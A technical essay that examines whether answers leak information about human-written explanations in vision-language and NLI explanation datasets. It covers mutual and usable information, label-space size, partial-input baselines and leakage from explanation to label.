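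The larger counts matter for an answer-only baseline because it receives the words "have fun" without the question or the other options. Someone who already has the question and its three options can learn at most log2 3, or 1.58 bits, more about the explanation from the right answer. The ceiling would also be 1.58 bits if the baseline received only "option A" instead of the answer's words, but the real figure would probably be close to zero, because the position of the right answer should have nothing to do with the explanation.

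*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which introduced VQA v2, reports that balancing the dataset raised the entropy of answers within each question type by 56% on average. This change makes it harder to guess an answer from the question, but it does not show how much an answer reveals to a baseline that has never seen the question. For that baseline, an answer such as "tennis" also indicates that the question was probably about sport, and entropy within a question type does not measure that information.

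### Few examples per answer

A larger label space raises the ceiling on how much an answer can reveal about its explanation, but leaves fewer training examples for each answer. Doubling the number of answers in a dataset of fixed size raises the ceiling by one bit and halves the average number of examples per answer. The table shows how much real datasets differ.

| Dataset | Distinct answers | Ceiling (log2 K) | Training examples | Examples per answer |
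|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI-VE | 3 | 1.58 bits | 401,717 | about 134,000 |
| ACT-X | 397 | 8.63 bits | 12,607 | about 32 |
| VQA-X (training set) | 1,147 | 10.16 bits | 29,459 | about 26 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 6,387 | 12.64 bits | 7,610 | about 1.2 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 12,992 | 13.67 bits | 9,741 | about 0.7 |

The CoS-E counts include wrong options, so the number of distinct correct answers must be lower. In version 1.11, for example, the training set cannot have more distinct correct answers than questions. The averages also overstate how many examples a typical VQA-X answer has, because common answers such as "yes" take up many of the examples and some answers may occur only once or twice.

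A model trained on 134,000 examples of each label can learn something close to the best stock sentence for "contradiction". If an answer appears only once in the training data, the model can do little more than memorise that explanation, unless it already has some information about what the answer means. A weak baseline on a dataset with many answers may therefore mean either that the answers reveal little about their explanations or that the model had too few examples to learn what they reveal.

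Giving the model the answer as text helps with this. Park and colleagues' explanation model received the answer as a choice from a fixed list and converted it into 300 numbers, which it had to learn during training. Before training, nothing in the model linked class 812, say, to waves. Ambsdorf gave GPT-2 the answer as a word, so it could use what it had already learned from web pages. It could write something sensible about "surfing" after very few examples, and perhaps even about "windsurfing" after none.

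### Usable information

Mutual information cannot capture this difference. Replacing each answer's words with a unique number loses no information, so I(A;E) stays exactly the same. The measure assumes an ideal reader who, unlike a trained model, knows every probability in the dataset and can carry out any computation.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of information that accounts for the reader's limitations. Its main example is an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. In Shannon's theory, the message contains as much information about the plans as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is almost useless to anyone else. Decrypting it adds no information in Shannon's sense, but makes the information usable. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the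 measure to testing datasets, similarly notes that in ordinary machine learning, the right representation can make existing information easier for a model to use. Replacing a class number with a word makes the label easier for a language model to use in the same way.

The definition starts with a predictive family V, a set of models that the reader may use, such as all the versions of GPT-2 that fine-tuning could produce. Given an answer a, a model f in this family assigns a probability f[a](e) to every possible explanation e. It can also receive an empty input, written ∅. Usable information, also called V-information, is then

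H_V(E|A) = the lowest average of log2(1/f[a](e)) that any f in V can achieve

H_V(E|∅) = the lowest average of log2(1/f[∅](e)) that any f in V can achieve

I_V(A→E) = H_V(E|∅) − H_V(E|A)

The quantity log2(1/f[a](e)) is the model's log loss in bits, which is lower when the model assigns the human explanation a higher probability. Usable information is therefore the number of bits by which the answer reduces the lowest average log loss achievable within the family. Xu and colleagues require that models in the family be able to ignore their input, so extra information never increases this lowest average loss. If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

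To estimate I_V(A→E), a researcher can fine-tune one copy of a language model to write explanations from an empty input and another, the answer-only baseline, to write them from the answer. The estimate is the first copy's average log loss on new human explanations minus the second's. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) point out in *REV* that V can be any neural network whose parameters can all be adjusted in training.

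Adding a full-input model gives a practical version of the chain-rule split. Suppose the average loss is 40 bits with no input, 34 bits with the answer alone, and 25 bits with the answer, the photograph and the question. The answer then provides 6 usable bits and the rest of the input another 9, so the answer accounts for 40% of the 15 bits the model can use. The remaining 25 bits come from the annotators' unpredictable choices and whatever this kind of model fails to learn.

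Ambsdorf's results do not give usable information in bits, because the thesis reports overlap metrics instead of log loss and has no model with an empty input. The baseline's METEOR scores are rough evidence of usable information, because they also rise when the baseline produces phrases that are common whatever the answer is.

Usable information has a direction, unlike mutual information. One variable can be easy to predict from another while the reverse is hard, as with a code that is easy to apply but hard to break. Most metrics for explanations that use this framework measure how much the explanation helps a model predict the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) also use the opposite direction within one such metric, *RORA*. They train a model to rewrite parts of an explanation to suit a given label, and they describe the training as a way of estimating the usable information from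 label to explanation given the task input. The answer-only baseline also measures usable information from label to explanation, but without the task input.

The ceiling of log2 K does not always apply to usable information. Xu and colleagues include a family of models that can predict only bell curves of a fixed width. If a quantity is either −1,000 or 1,000, such a model cannot split its prediction between the two values, so it predicts badly until it learns which is correct. A single yes-or-no variable can therefore improve its predictions by far more than one bit.

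Language models do not have this problem, at least in principle, because they can divide their probability among many sentences. Averaging the answer-only model's predictions over all answers, weighted by how common each answer is, gives a predictor that needs no input. Its loss on an example with answer a is at most log2(1/p(a)) bits higher than the answer-only model's, and the average of log2(1/p(a)) over the dataset is H(A). If the family includes this averaged predictor, then I_V(A→E) cannot exceed H(A). An estimate of 4 bits for a dataset with three labels would therefore suggest that the empty-input model was badly trained.

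Estimates also depend on the amount of data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, if the family of models is not too complex. The family can overfit if it is very flexible, or miss the relationship between answer and explanation if it is very simple. The e-SNLI-VE dataset has about 14 times as many training examples as VQA-X, so its estimate should be considerably more reliable.

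Usable information can also be calculated for a single example by subtracting the answer-only model's loss on the explanation from the loss of the model with no input. The result can be negative, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets as a case where the model would have done better to ignore its input. For example, if an annotator explained the answer "surfing" by pointing to a competition banner on the beach, a model that had learned to associate surfing with waves and surfboards might have a higher loss on that explanation than a model given no answer.

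## Do other datasets show the same effect of label-space size?

Other datasets give some support to the idea that having more possible answers makes explanations easier to guess from the answer, but none isolates the effect. The closest match to Ambsdorf's experiment is a 2016 study of bird photographs, which included an answer-only baseline. Other datasets provide less direct evidence, such as how much worse explanations get when a model receives a wrong answer.

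### Two hundred bird species

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained models to explain why a bird belongs to its species. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, with five human-written sentences for each photograph. Their "definition" model received only the species, so it wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species. Their "description" model received only the photograph.

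| Model | Input | Extra reward in training | METEOR | CIDEr | Average expert rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | species | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 2.92 |
| Description | photograph | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | species and photograph | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | photograph | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 3.22 |
| Full model | species and photograph | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 2.78 |

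The definition model scored slightly higher than the description model, which surprised Hendricks and colleagues. It reached 96% of the full model's METEOR score and 77% of its CIDEr score. Little of the CIDEr gap came from the photograph. Giving the model the photograph as well as the species raised CIDEr by only 0.9 points, from 43.8 to 44.7. Another 12 points came from adding a training reward for sentences that let a separate classifier identify the species.

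Two design choices probably narrowed the gap between the definition and description models. The description model's image features came from a network that could recognise the species with 84% accuracy, so they contained much of the label's information too. The definition model received each species as a list of numbers, which Hendricks and colleagues made by averaging a captioning model's internal state over the training sentences for that species, so the label was a kind of summary of how people had described the species.

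Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five models' sentences for 91 randomly chosen photographs. The definition model came second, after the full model. (The paper's text puts the description model second, but this contradicts its table.) The average ranks are all close to 3, the average that random ranking would give, and with so few photographs the differences could easily be due to chance.

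A sentence based on the species alone can also be wrong about a particular bird. For downy woodpeckers, the definition model generated "a red spot on its head", which was right for one test photograph and wrong for another.

The main limitation is that people wrote these sentences to describe the birds, not to explain why each one belonged to its species. The definition model therefore scores high because birds of the same species look alike, and it might not do as well on real explanations. Descriptions and explanations can differ greatly. On ACT-X, the activity dataset, Park and colleagues found that a model trained on descriptions scored 20.3 CIDEr against human explanations, while the same model trained on explanations scored 58.7.

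The bird sentences also seem to carry only part of the 7.64 bits of information that 200 labels allow. The classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used for the reward identified the species from unseen human sentences only 22% of the time. Many sentences, such as one about a white bird with grey wings, fit several species.

### Wrong answers on ACT-X and VQA-X

Park and colleagues tested their explanation model with the correct answer and again with the answer their system predicted. Both times, the model also received the photograph and, on VQA-X, the question. On ACT-X, which has 397 activities, using predicted answers cut CIDEr from 58.7 to 22.0. On VQA-X, CIDEr fell only from 73.4 to 71.3.

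This suggests that the ACT-X model relied heavily on the label. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a photograph of manual labour that the model mislabelled as power yoga. Its explanation was that the man was sitting on a yoga mat.

A wrong answer may lower a VQA-X score less because the question still indicates the topic. For the question "Is the water calm?", the model's explanation for "no" mentioned waves, and its explanation for "yes" mentioned the absence of waves. The two explanations contradict each other but share some words.

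The two answering models probably differ in accuracy, which confounds the comparison. Switching to predicted answers changes nothing when the prediction is correct, so a less accurate answering model will cause a larger drop. Park and colleagues pretrained the VQA-X answering model on the much larger VQA v2 dataset, while the ACT-X model had only 12,607 training photographs. They did not report the ACT-X model's accuracy.

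Accuracy alone probably cannot explain the difference, though. In *CLEVR-X*, a version of the same model scored 76.4% for its answers on VQA-X. If about 24% of the answers were also wrong in the original experiment, the 2.1-point drop in CIDEr averages about 9 points per wrong answer. On ACT-X, the drop averages 36.7 points per wrong answer if every prediction was wrong, and more if some were right. A wrong answer therefore lowered CIDEr at least four times as much on ACT-X, assuming nothing else changed between the two tests.

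Some of that drop came from wrong labels misleading the model. In the 2016 paper, Park and colleagues also trained a captioning model to write explanations from the photograph without any answer. It had a CIDEr score of 40.7 on ACT-X, compared with 22.0 for the model given predicted answers. Relative to having no label, the correct label raised the score by about 18 points and the predicted label lowered it by about 19. This split is approximate because the captioning model had a different design.

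On VQA-X, the captioning model scored 43.6, compared with 72.1 for the main model. The captioning model saw neither the question nor the answer, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from missing each one. These scores are not comparable with the 2018 ones because the 2016 version of VQA-X was smaller and had five reference explanations per test question instead of three.

A later model shows a similar pattern. *NLX-GPT* reports a CIDEr score of 74.9 on ACT-X when every explanation counts. *Uni-NLX* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023) reports 111.8 for the same model when only explanations of correct answers count. The gap is much smaller on VQA-X, where the corresponding scores are 97.2 and 110.6. Excluding wrong answers also removes the harder photographs, so this is weaker evidence than switching the answers for the same photographs.

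The results suggest that ACT-X depends more on the label than VQA-X does, even though it has fewer possible answers (397 versus 1,236), so other factors seem to matter too. One likely reason is that every ACT-X label names a specific activity, while many VQA-X answers are just "yes" or "no". Another is that ACT-X has no questions, so the label is the only text the model receives.

### Explanations copied from the training data

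Park and colleagues also found that 29.70% of their model's explanations on VQA-X were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% on ACT-X. They then measured copying in models trained on ordinary descriptions from COCO and MHP, the photograph collections used for VQA-X and ACT-X.

| Training sentences | Average words | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-X explanations | 8.1 | 29.70% |
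| COCO descriptions | 10.6 | 7.00% |
| ACT-X explanations | 13 | 0.66% |
| MHP descriptions | 15 | 0.11% |

There are simpler reasons for the difference than VQA-X answers coming with stock explanations. Park and colleagues suggest that the VQA-X training sentences were not varied enough, because each question had only one explanation, while the other three datasets had at least three sentences per photograph. Length could also matter, because a model is much more likely to reproduce a short sentence exactly. The share of copies falls steadily as the sentences get longer, and ACT-X annotators had to write at least ten words.

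Copying also doesn't show that the answer determined the explanation. The VQA-X model had the photograph and the question, and could have used either to choose a suitable training sentence.

### Random explanations

*CLEVR-X* extends a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. The questions have 28 possible answers, and a program writes the explanations from templates. The paper compares PJ-X, the model that Park and colleagues designed, with a baseline that picks a random explanation from the training set for each test question.

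| Dataset | Distinct answers | Random explanation, METEOR | PJ-X, METEOR | Random explanation, CIDEr | PJ-X, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI-VE | 3 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 2.6 | 72.5 |
| CLEVR-X | 28 | 16.6 | 58.9 | 30.4 | 639.8 |
| VQA-X | 1,236 | 6.5 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 82.7 |

The paper concludes that a trivial approach cannot score well on CLEVR-X, even with only 28 answers and a vocabulary of 96 words. The small vocabulary makes chance matches more likely, but the number of answers is irrelevant because the baseline chooses an explanation without looking at the answer.

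Another reason a random explanation is a weaker baseline than an answer-only model is that it could be any sentence in the training set, however unusual, while a trained model learns to write typical sentences that match many references. Ambsdorf's answer-only baseline beat the random explanations by about 11 METEOR points on VQA-X and about 3 on e-SNLI-VE. The gain should be larger on VQA-X if the answers there reveal more, but some of the gain would have occurred even if the answers revealed nothing.

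An answer-only model could infer part of a CLEVR-X explanation from the answer. The explanation for a question about an object's colour always mentions that colour, and the explanation for a counting question describes the objects counted. The model would still have to guess most of the shapes and positions. The low score for random explanations therefore doesn't show how well an answer-only model would do.

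### How the explanations were written

The way explanations are written can matter more than the number of possible answers. ImageNetX, which has 1,000 object categories, is an extreme case. Sammani and Deligiannis created it by giving ChatGPT the name of each category, collecting 50 descriptions of its physical features, and attaching them to photographs from that category.

ChatGPT generated the explanations without access to the photographs, so once the category is known, the photographs add no information about the explanation. In the notation of the chain rule, I(X;E|A) is zero. An ideal answer-only model would therefore do as well as an ideal full-input model. For example, one explanation for a photograph of a bald eagle includes the claim that these birds can weigh up to 14 pounds, which nobody could learn from the picture.

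The scores give no hint of this. Counting only correct answers, NLX-GPT had a CIDEr score of 107.4 on ImageNetX and 110.6 on VQA-X.

*VQA-E* (2018) introduced a dataset with 12,450 distinct answers, about ten times as many as VQA-X, but its explanations depend heavily on the photograph. A program made them by merging each question and answer with a human-written caption. A model given only the photograph scored 48.58 on CIDEr, compared with 13.42 for one given only the question. The paper includes no answer-only model, but such a model would have to guess most of the caption's details.

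Rules about naming the answer could also change the result. ACT-X annotators had to avoid naming the activity. In *Class-Grounded Batik Captioning under Scarce Text Annotation* (2026), a study of captions for Indonesian textiles, the instructions for machine-written training captions require the class name in the first sentence. An answer-only model could always get the class name right, regardless of the number of classes.

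### Comparing the answer-only baselines

The bird dataset brings the number of datasets with an answer-only baseline to three. The percentages below compare each baseline with its full model.

| Dataset | Distinct answers | Share of METEOR | Share of CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI-VE | 3 | 45% | 15% |
| Bird species | 200 | 96% | 77% |
| VQA-X | 1,236 | 87% | 80% |

The dataset with three labels is far behind the other two on both metrics, which fits the idea that a small label space limits what an answer can reveal. Which of the other two, the bird dataset or VQA-X, comes first depends on the metric, and this may be because their effective numbers of answers are similar. The bird species are about equally common, so their effective number is close to 200, which is near the rough estimate for VQA-X.

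Three datasets can at best suggest a trend, particularly when they differ in many other ways. The models, number of reference sentences and kind of text all vary, and only the e-SNLI-VE labels give no information about the subject of the photograph.

### Merging the labels of one dataset

A better test would change the number of answers within a single dataset. ACT-X would suit this well because it has 397 specific labels and no questions. A researcher could train an answer-only baseline on the original labels, then merge them into 100 groups, then 30, 10, 3 and 1, retraining each time. Plotting the score against the number of groups would show the effect of label-space size with the photographs, explanations and metric held constant. The one-group version would also serve as a no-input baseline.

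Merging labels can remove information about the explanation but never add any. An ideal model's log loss would therefore stay the same or increase with each merge. A real model might improve at first, because each merged label would have more training examples.

How labels are merged matters. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) arranges labels in a tree and replaces each one with a broader category. "Road biking" and "mountain biking" could both become "cycling", which would probably reveal almost as much about the explanation, because explanations of both tend to mention bicycles and helmets. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed* (2023) instead merges classes by their index numbers, which is effectively random. "Road biking" might then be merged with "mowing lawn", and no single sentence would explain both well.

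Running both versions with groups of similar sizes would show whether only the number of answers matters. If so, both should give similar scores for the same number of groups. If merging by meaning preserves much more of the score, the distinctions the labels make also matter.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed* also divides each class into two at random. Doing the same to ACT-X would be another useful check. It would double the number of labels to 794 without adding any information about the explanations, so the baseline should not improve.

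Replacing every label, including the original 397, with an arbitrary code would keep GPT-2's pretrained associations with words such as "cycling" from distorting the comparison.

Nobody appears to have published this test for text explanations. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* applies label merging to finding objects in images. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) varies the number of broad classes in an image dataset from 5 to 20, but measures classification accuracy.

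Even with three groups, ACT-X would differ from e-SNLI-VE, because labels such as "sport", "housework" and "music", unlike "contradiction", would still indicate what is in the photograph. If three groups were enough for the ACT-X baseline to keep most of its advantage over the one-group version, the low score on e-SNLI-VE would probably be due more to the kind of label than to the number of labels.

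## Can a dataset pass the answer-only check and still have predictable explanations?

Yes, because an answer-only baseline tests only whether the answer by itself makes the explanation predictable. Even if the baseline scores badly, a model might still guess the explanation from the question, or from the question and answer together, without the photograph. The baseline may also score badly because its model was too weak to find a pattern that a better one would find.

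### Labels hidden from partial-input baselines

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated the problem for label prediction by building deliberately flawed versions of SNLI. For the first version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" therefore appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". Because the hypothesis is the same for all three labels, a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, but a full-input model can get every example right by copying the label from the premise.

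A premise-only baseline would expose this flaw immediately, so the second version hides the label from both baselines. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The label depends on the pair:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
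| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label occurs once in every row and column, so knowing one code word doesn't help predict the label. On a dataset of only these nine pairs, both single-sentence baselines would stay at chance, while a full-input model could get every label right.

The real SNLI has milder patterns of this kind. A BERT-based classifier got 70.10% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone and 88.28% with the full premise. When Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%, eliminating about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one example, the model correctly chose "contradiction" for the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the added noun "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but children who face a camera in SNLI captions are often smiling. The usual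 hypothesis-only test cannot detect this shortcut because it leaves out the premise.

### When the question and answer are enough

An explanation can be predictable from the question and answer together even when the answer alone reveals very little about it. If the question is "Is it cloudy?" and the answer is "no", most people would give an explanation like "the sky is clear", and a model could write this without an image of the sky.

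Suppose that a dataset contains only these four cases, all equally common:

| Question | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is it cloudy? | yes | there are clouds in the sky |
| Is it cloudy? | no | the sky is clear |
| Is it sunny? | yes | the sky is clear |
| Is it sunny? | no | there are clouds in the sky |

Each answer occurs equally often with both explanations, and so does each question. A model given only the answer or only the question would be right half the time, no better than a model with no input. A model given both would always be right.

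The chain rule shows where the information is. If Q is the question and P is the photograph, then

H(E) = I(A;E) + I(Q;E|A) + I(P;E|A,Q) + H(E|A,Q,P)

An answer-only baseline tests the first term. Only the third term is information a model must get from the photograph once it has the question and answer. In the cloudy example, the second term is 1 bit and the others are zero, so the dataset passes the answer-only check even though no explanation requires the photograph. This could matter for VQA-X, because "yes" and "no" made up more than a third of the answers in the original VQA data.

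The film-scene dataset VCR passes one check and fails another. In one of its tasks, a model receives a question and its correct answer and must choose the right rationale from four options. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reuses each correct option as a wrong option for three other questions. Each rationale is right only a quarter of the time, so a model can't recognise correct rationales by their wording.

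This worked as intended, because BERT chose correctly only 26.2% of the time when it saw only the four rationales. When it also saw the question and answer, but not the image, it reached 64.5%. The paper's model, which used the image, reached 67.3%. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that VCR had no shortcut, even though a text-only model came within three points of the one that used the image.

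Choosing a rationale is easier than writing one, because a model can reject options that don't fit the question. People also scored 93.0%, so the image may contain evidence that the 2018 model didn't use.

### The hypothesis-only test on e-SNLI

A weak model can make a dataset look safe. For example, Camburu and colleagues' hypothesis-only model wrote a correct explanation only 6.83% of the time, while a classifier with the same encoder got 66% of the labels right.

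The encoder turned the hypothesis into a list of 4,096 numbers. An LSTM, a type of neural network common before models like GPT-2, then wrote the explanation one word at a time. It received the list again at every step so that it would not lose information about the hypothesis. It never received the premise or the label.

Camburu and colleagues gave a third of a point to an explanation that included one of three necessary reasons. For entailment, the writer had to justify every part of the hypothesis missing from the premise. For neutral and contradiction, one good reason was enough.

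The tenfold difference between 6.83% and 66% arose partly because explanations were harder for their models to get right than labels. Their most similar full-input model, which also had no attention mechanism and trained only on explanations, got 49.8% of them right. The hypothesis-only model therefore reached about 14% of the full-input score for explanations, compared with about 79% for labels (66% out of 84%). By this measure, shortcuts were still much less useful for explanations, but by a factor of about six rather than ten.

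A stronger model would probably predict the explanations better. The LSTM's predictions of human explanations kept improving as Camburu and colleagues enlarged it, and they stopped enlarging it for practical reasons. The LSTM also wasn't pretrained on web pages, as GPT-2 was, which would have taught it many facts that e-SNLI explanations rely on.

Many of these explanations hardly depend on the premise. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues note in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) that most are general knowledge, such as "A dog is an animal". If the hypothesis is "An animal is running" and the label is entailment, a model could guess that the animal is a dog and often be right.

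The label also matters, because it indicates what kind of reason to give. When Ambsdorf gave GPT-2 both the hypothesis and the predicted label, it almost matched the full model's METEOR score on e-SNLI-VE without image features.

### Stock phrases and generic reasons

Annotators' writing habits make this kind of guessing easier. While collecting e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues noticed that some workers were pasting whole sentences into templates. A common one for neutral pairs was "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". The researchers considered these explanations uninformative, so they compiled a list of templates, 56 according to Wiegreffe and Marasović, and searched for explanations fewer than ten edits away from one. They then collected new explanations for these examples, about 11% of the dataset.

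The filter caught explanations that copied whole sentences, but shorter versions of the same formulas remained. *Make Up Your Mind!* gives a typical one for each label:

- **Contradiction:** "One cannot X and Y simultaneously"
- **Neutral:** "Just because X, doesn't mean Y"
- **Entailment:** "X implies Y"

Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the explanations still largely follow 28 such templates, each specific to one label. They argue that this isn't always a fault. If a hypothesis is true because a dog is a kind of animal, there are few sensible ways to explain it. They recommend studying how people naturally explain a task before collecting a dataset, and building any common structure into the instructions.

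Even a good template makes an explanation more predictable. The label suggests the template, and the hypothesis often supplies some of the words that fill it. Given the hypothesis "A man is sleeping" and the label contradiction, a model could write "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" by guessing only "eat". An answer-only baseline has to guess both activities, so it scores poorly on e-SNLI-VE even though much of each explanation is formulaic.

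Some repetition in explanations is unrelated to the answer. In version 1.11 of CoS-E, the dataset of everyday questions, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" is the explanation for 529 of the 10,962 examples. A model that always wrote this sentence would match the human explanation nearly 5% of the time without any input. Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that one annotator was responsible for the repetition.

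VQA-X has fewer fixed formulas but many generic reasons. Kayser and colleagues point out that "Because there is a bed in the room" would justify the answer "bedroom" for almost any photograph of a bedroom. An answer-only baseline can detect this because the word "bedroom" suggests a bed. It would probably miss the same problem if the question were "Is this a bedroom?" and the answer were "yes".

Human ratings may not reveal the problem either. When asked which sport people are playing, two of the four models Kayser and colleagues compared wrote "they are holding tennis rackets". This sentence scored 0.89 out of 1 for one model and 1 for the other, even though someone could guess it from the answer "tennis" alone.

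### Text-only models rated by people

*Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) used human ratings to compare models with and without access to the image. The text-only model was GPT-2, fine-tuned to write a rationale from the question and the correct answer, or from the hypothesis and the correct label. Six other versions also received information about the image, such as the objects in it, the main activity, or what the people probably intended.

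The experiment covered VCR, e-SNLI-VE and VQA-E (a separate dataset from VQA-X, with explanations made from captions). The researchers left out e-SNLI-VE's neutral examples because too many of the training labels were wrong. For about 250 examples per dataset, three crowd workers judged whether each rationale supported the answer. The table gives the average percentage who said yes. The last column comes from a separate test in which the workers judged the text-only model's rationales without seeing the image.

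| Dataset | Text-only model | Best model with image | Human-written | Text-only model, raters ignore image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR | 53.1 | 60.9 | 87.2 | 70.6 |
| e-SNLI-VE, contradiction | 46.9 | 61.0 | 80.8 | 74.5 |
| e-SNLI-VE, entailment | 46.8 | 38.1 | 77.0 | 46.3 |
| VQA-E | 47.2 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 68.3 |

Image information helped on VCR, VQA-E and the contradictions, but the text-only model still got about 75% to 87% of the best model's score. The comparison slightly favors the models given the image, because the table shows whichever of the six did best on the rated examples.

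On every dataset except the entailments, the text-only model's ratings fell by 17 to 28 points when the workers could see the image. Marasović and colleagues took this drop to confirm that the text-only model could not write visually plausible rationales by exploiting cues in the text. That seems too strong. The drop shows that text alone was often not enough, but the workers who saw the image still accepted about half of the model's rationales.

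The text-only model's rationales also included more content unrelated to the image. On the contradictions, 44.7% of ratings found its rationales free of such content, compared with 66.1% for the best model with image information.

On the entailments, the text-only model did better than all six models that received the image. The researchers suspected a flaw in the data, since the annotators had written their explanations for captions that the models never received. For a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, the hypothesis is "A dog plays with a tennis ball" and the human explanation is "A dog jumping is how he plays". The annotator mentioned jumping because it was in the caption, and nothing in particular would lead a model to choose that detail.

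Explanations like this one are hard to predict because they fit their inputs badly, not because they make good use of the photograph. A dataset full of them could therefore pass every partial-input test. This is another reason to run a full-input model alongside the baselines. If that model also scores badly, low baseline scores are not good evidence that the explanations depend on the full input.

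### Locating the leak with several baselines

A more informative check uses four partial-input baselines. For e-SNLI-VE, the hypothesis takes the place of the question.

| What the model receives | What a high score suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answers have stock explanations | "surfing" suggests a wave and a surfboard |
| Question | Explanations reuse the question's words or subject | "Is the man cooking?" suggests a sentence about cooking |
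| Question and answer | The two together largely determine the explanation | "Is it cloudy?" and "no" suggest a clear sky |
| Photograph | Explanations resemble captions | A kitchen suggests "a man is standing in a kitchen" |

The baselines should start from the same pretrained model and use the same test examples, so that only the input differs. If the question-and-answer model does much better than the question-only and answer-only models, the leak comes from combining the two. If it also matches the full-input model, the photograph adds little that the metric can detect.

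None of the experiments above ran all four on one dataset. Ambsdorf tested the answer alone and the question with the answer. *VQA-E* tested the other two, the question alone and the photograph alone, and compared them with a model that received both:

| Input on VQA-E | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 7.98 | 13.42 |
| Photograph | 12.38 | 48.58 |
| Question and photograph | 14.07 | 61.55 |

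With only the photograph, the model reached 88% of the METEOR score and 79% of the CIDEr score it got with both inputs. An explanation should use the photograph as evidence, so a high photograph-only score raises a different concern from the other three. The model may be describing the scene without addressing the question. In VQA-E's user study, people rated even the most relevant original captions an average of 2.72 out of 5 for relevance to the question and answer, compared with 4.23 for the explanations made from them.

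A high baseline score shows that a model could use a shortcut, but the model may not rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on SNLI in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. The language model RoBERTa got 70% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote the premises of 300 examples so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they edited the premise to move the girl from a green field to the Sahara and put her on the ox's back, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

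A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its original answer. The full-input model chose the new label about 73% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A similar test for explanations could keep the question and answer but change the photograph. If the answer is "surfing" and the new photograph shows a dog on the surfboard, a model that uses the photograph should stop writing about a person.

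## Is this the same as an explanation that gives away its answer?

No, an answer-only baseline measures how much the label reveals about the explanation, while an explanation that gives away its answer leaks information in the other direction. The two are easy to confuse because the tests for them use the same pairs of answers and explanations, but a dataset can have a lot of one kind of leakage and very little of the other.

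The two kinds also distort different scores. If the answer makes the explanation predictable, a model can earn a high overlap score without using the evidence. An explanation that gives away the answer can score well on metrics that reward explanations for helping someone predict the answer, simply by stating it.

### How often an explanation gives away its answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model, to choose the answer from the human explanation alone. On CoS-E, the dataset of everyday questions, the model also received the answer options but not the question. The table shows how often this model was right, and how often a second model was right when given both the explanation and the full input.

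| Dataset | Options | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from explanation | Accuracy from explanation and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 3 | 33% | 97.67% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 3 | 33% | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 5 | 20% | 68.63% | 80.84% |

Camburu and colleagues had already reached 96.83% on e-SNLI with an older type of network, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Accuracy is high partly because they asked annotators for explanations that make sense without the two sentences. For example, they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to a remark that nothing shows the people are women, which doesn't make clear who "the people" are. CoS-E explanations depend on the question more often, which is probably why adding the question helped much more there.

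A correct explanation doesn't always determine the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

### Why the label reveals so little in return

Fano's inequality, the source of the earlier minimum of about 1.4 shared bits for e-SNLI, converts these accuracies into bits. If a model guesses the answer from the explanation with error rate p, and there are K possible answers, then

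H(A|E) ≤ h(p) + p × log2(K − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. On e-SNLI, p is 0.0233, so the two terms are 0.160 and 0.023 bits. Subtracting their sum from the 1.58 bits of three equally common labels leaves 1.40.

Those 1.40 bits are nearly enough to determine the label, but they are a small part of the information in the explanation. Similarly, you can identify the country almost for certain from a postal address, but knowing the country helps very little in identifying the street. Knowing either the address or the country reduces uncertainty about the other by the same number of bits, but there is far more uncertainty about the address to begin with.

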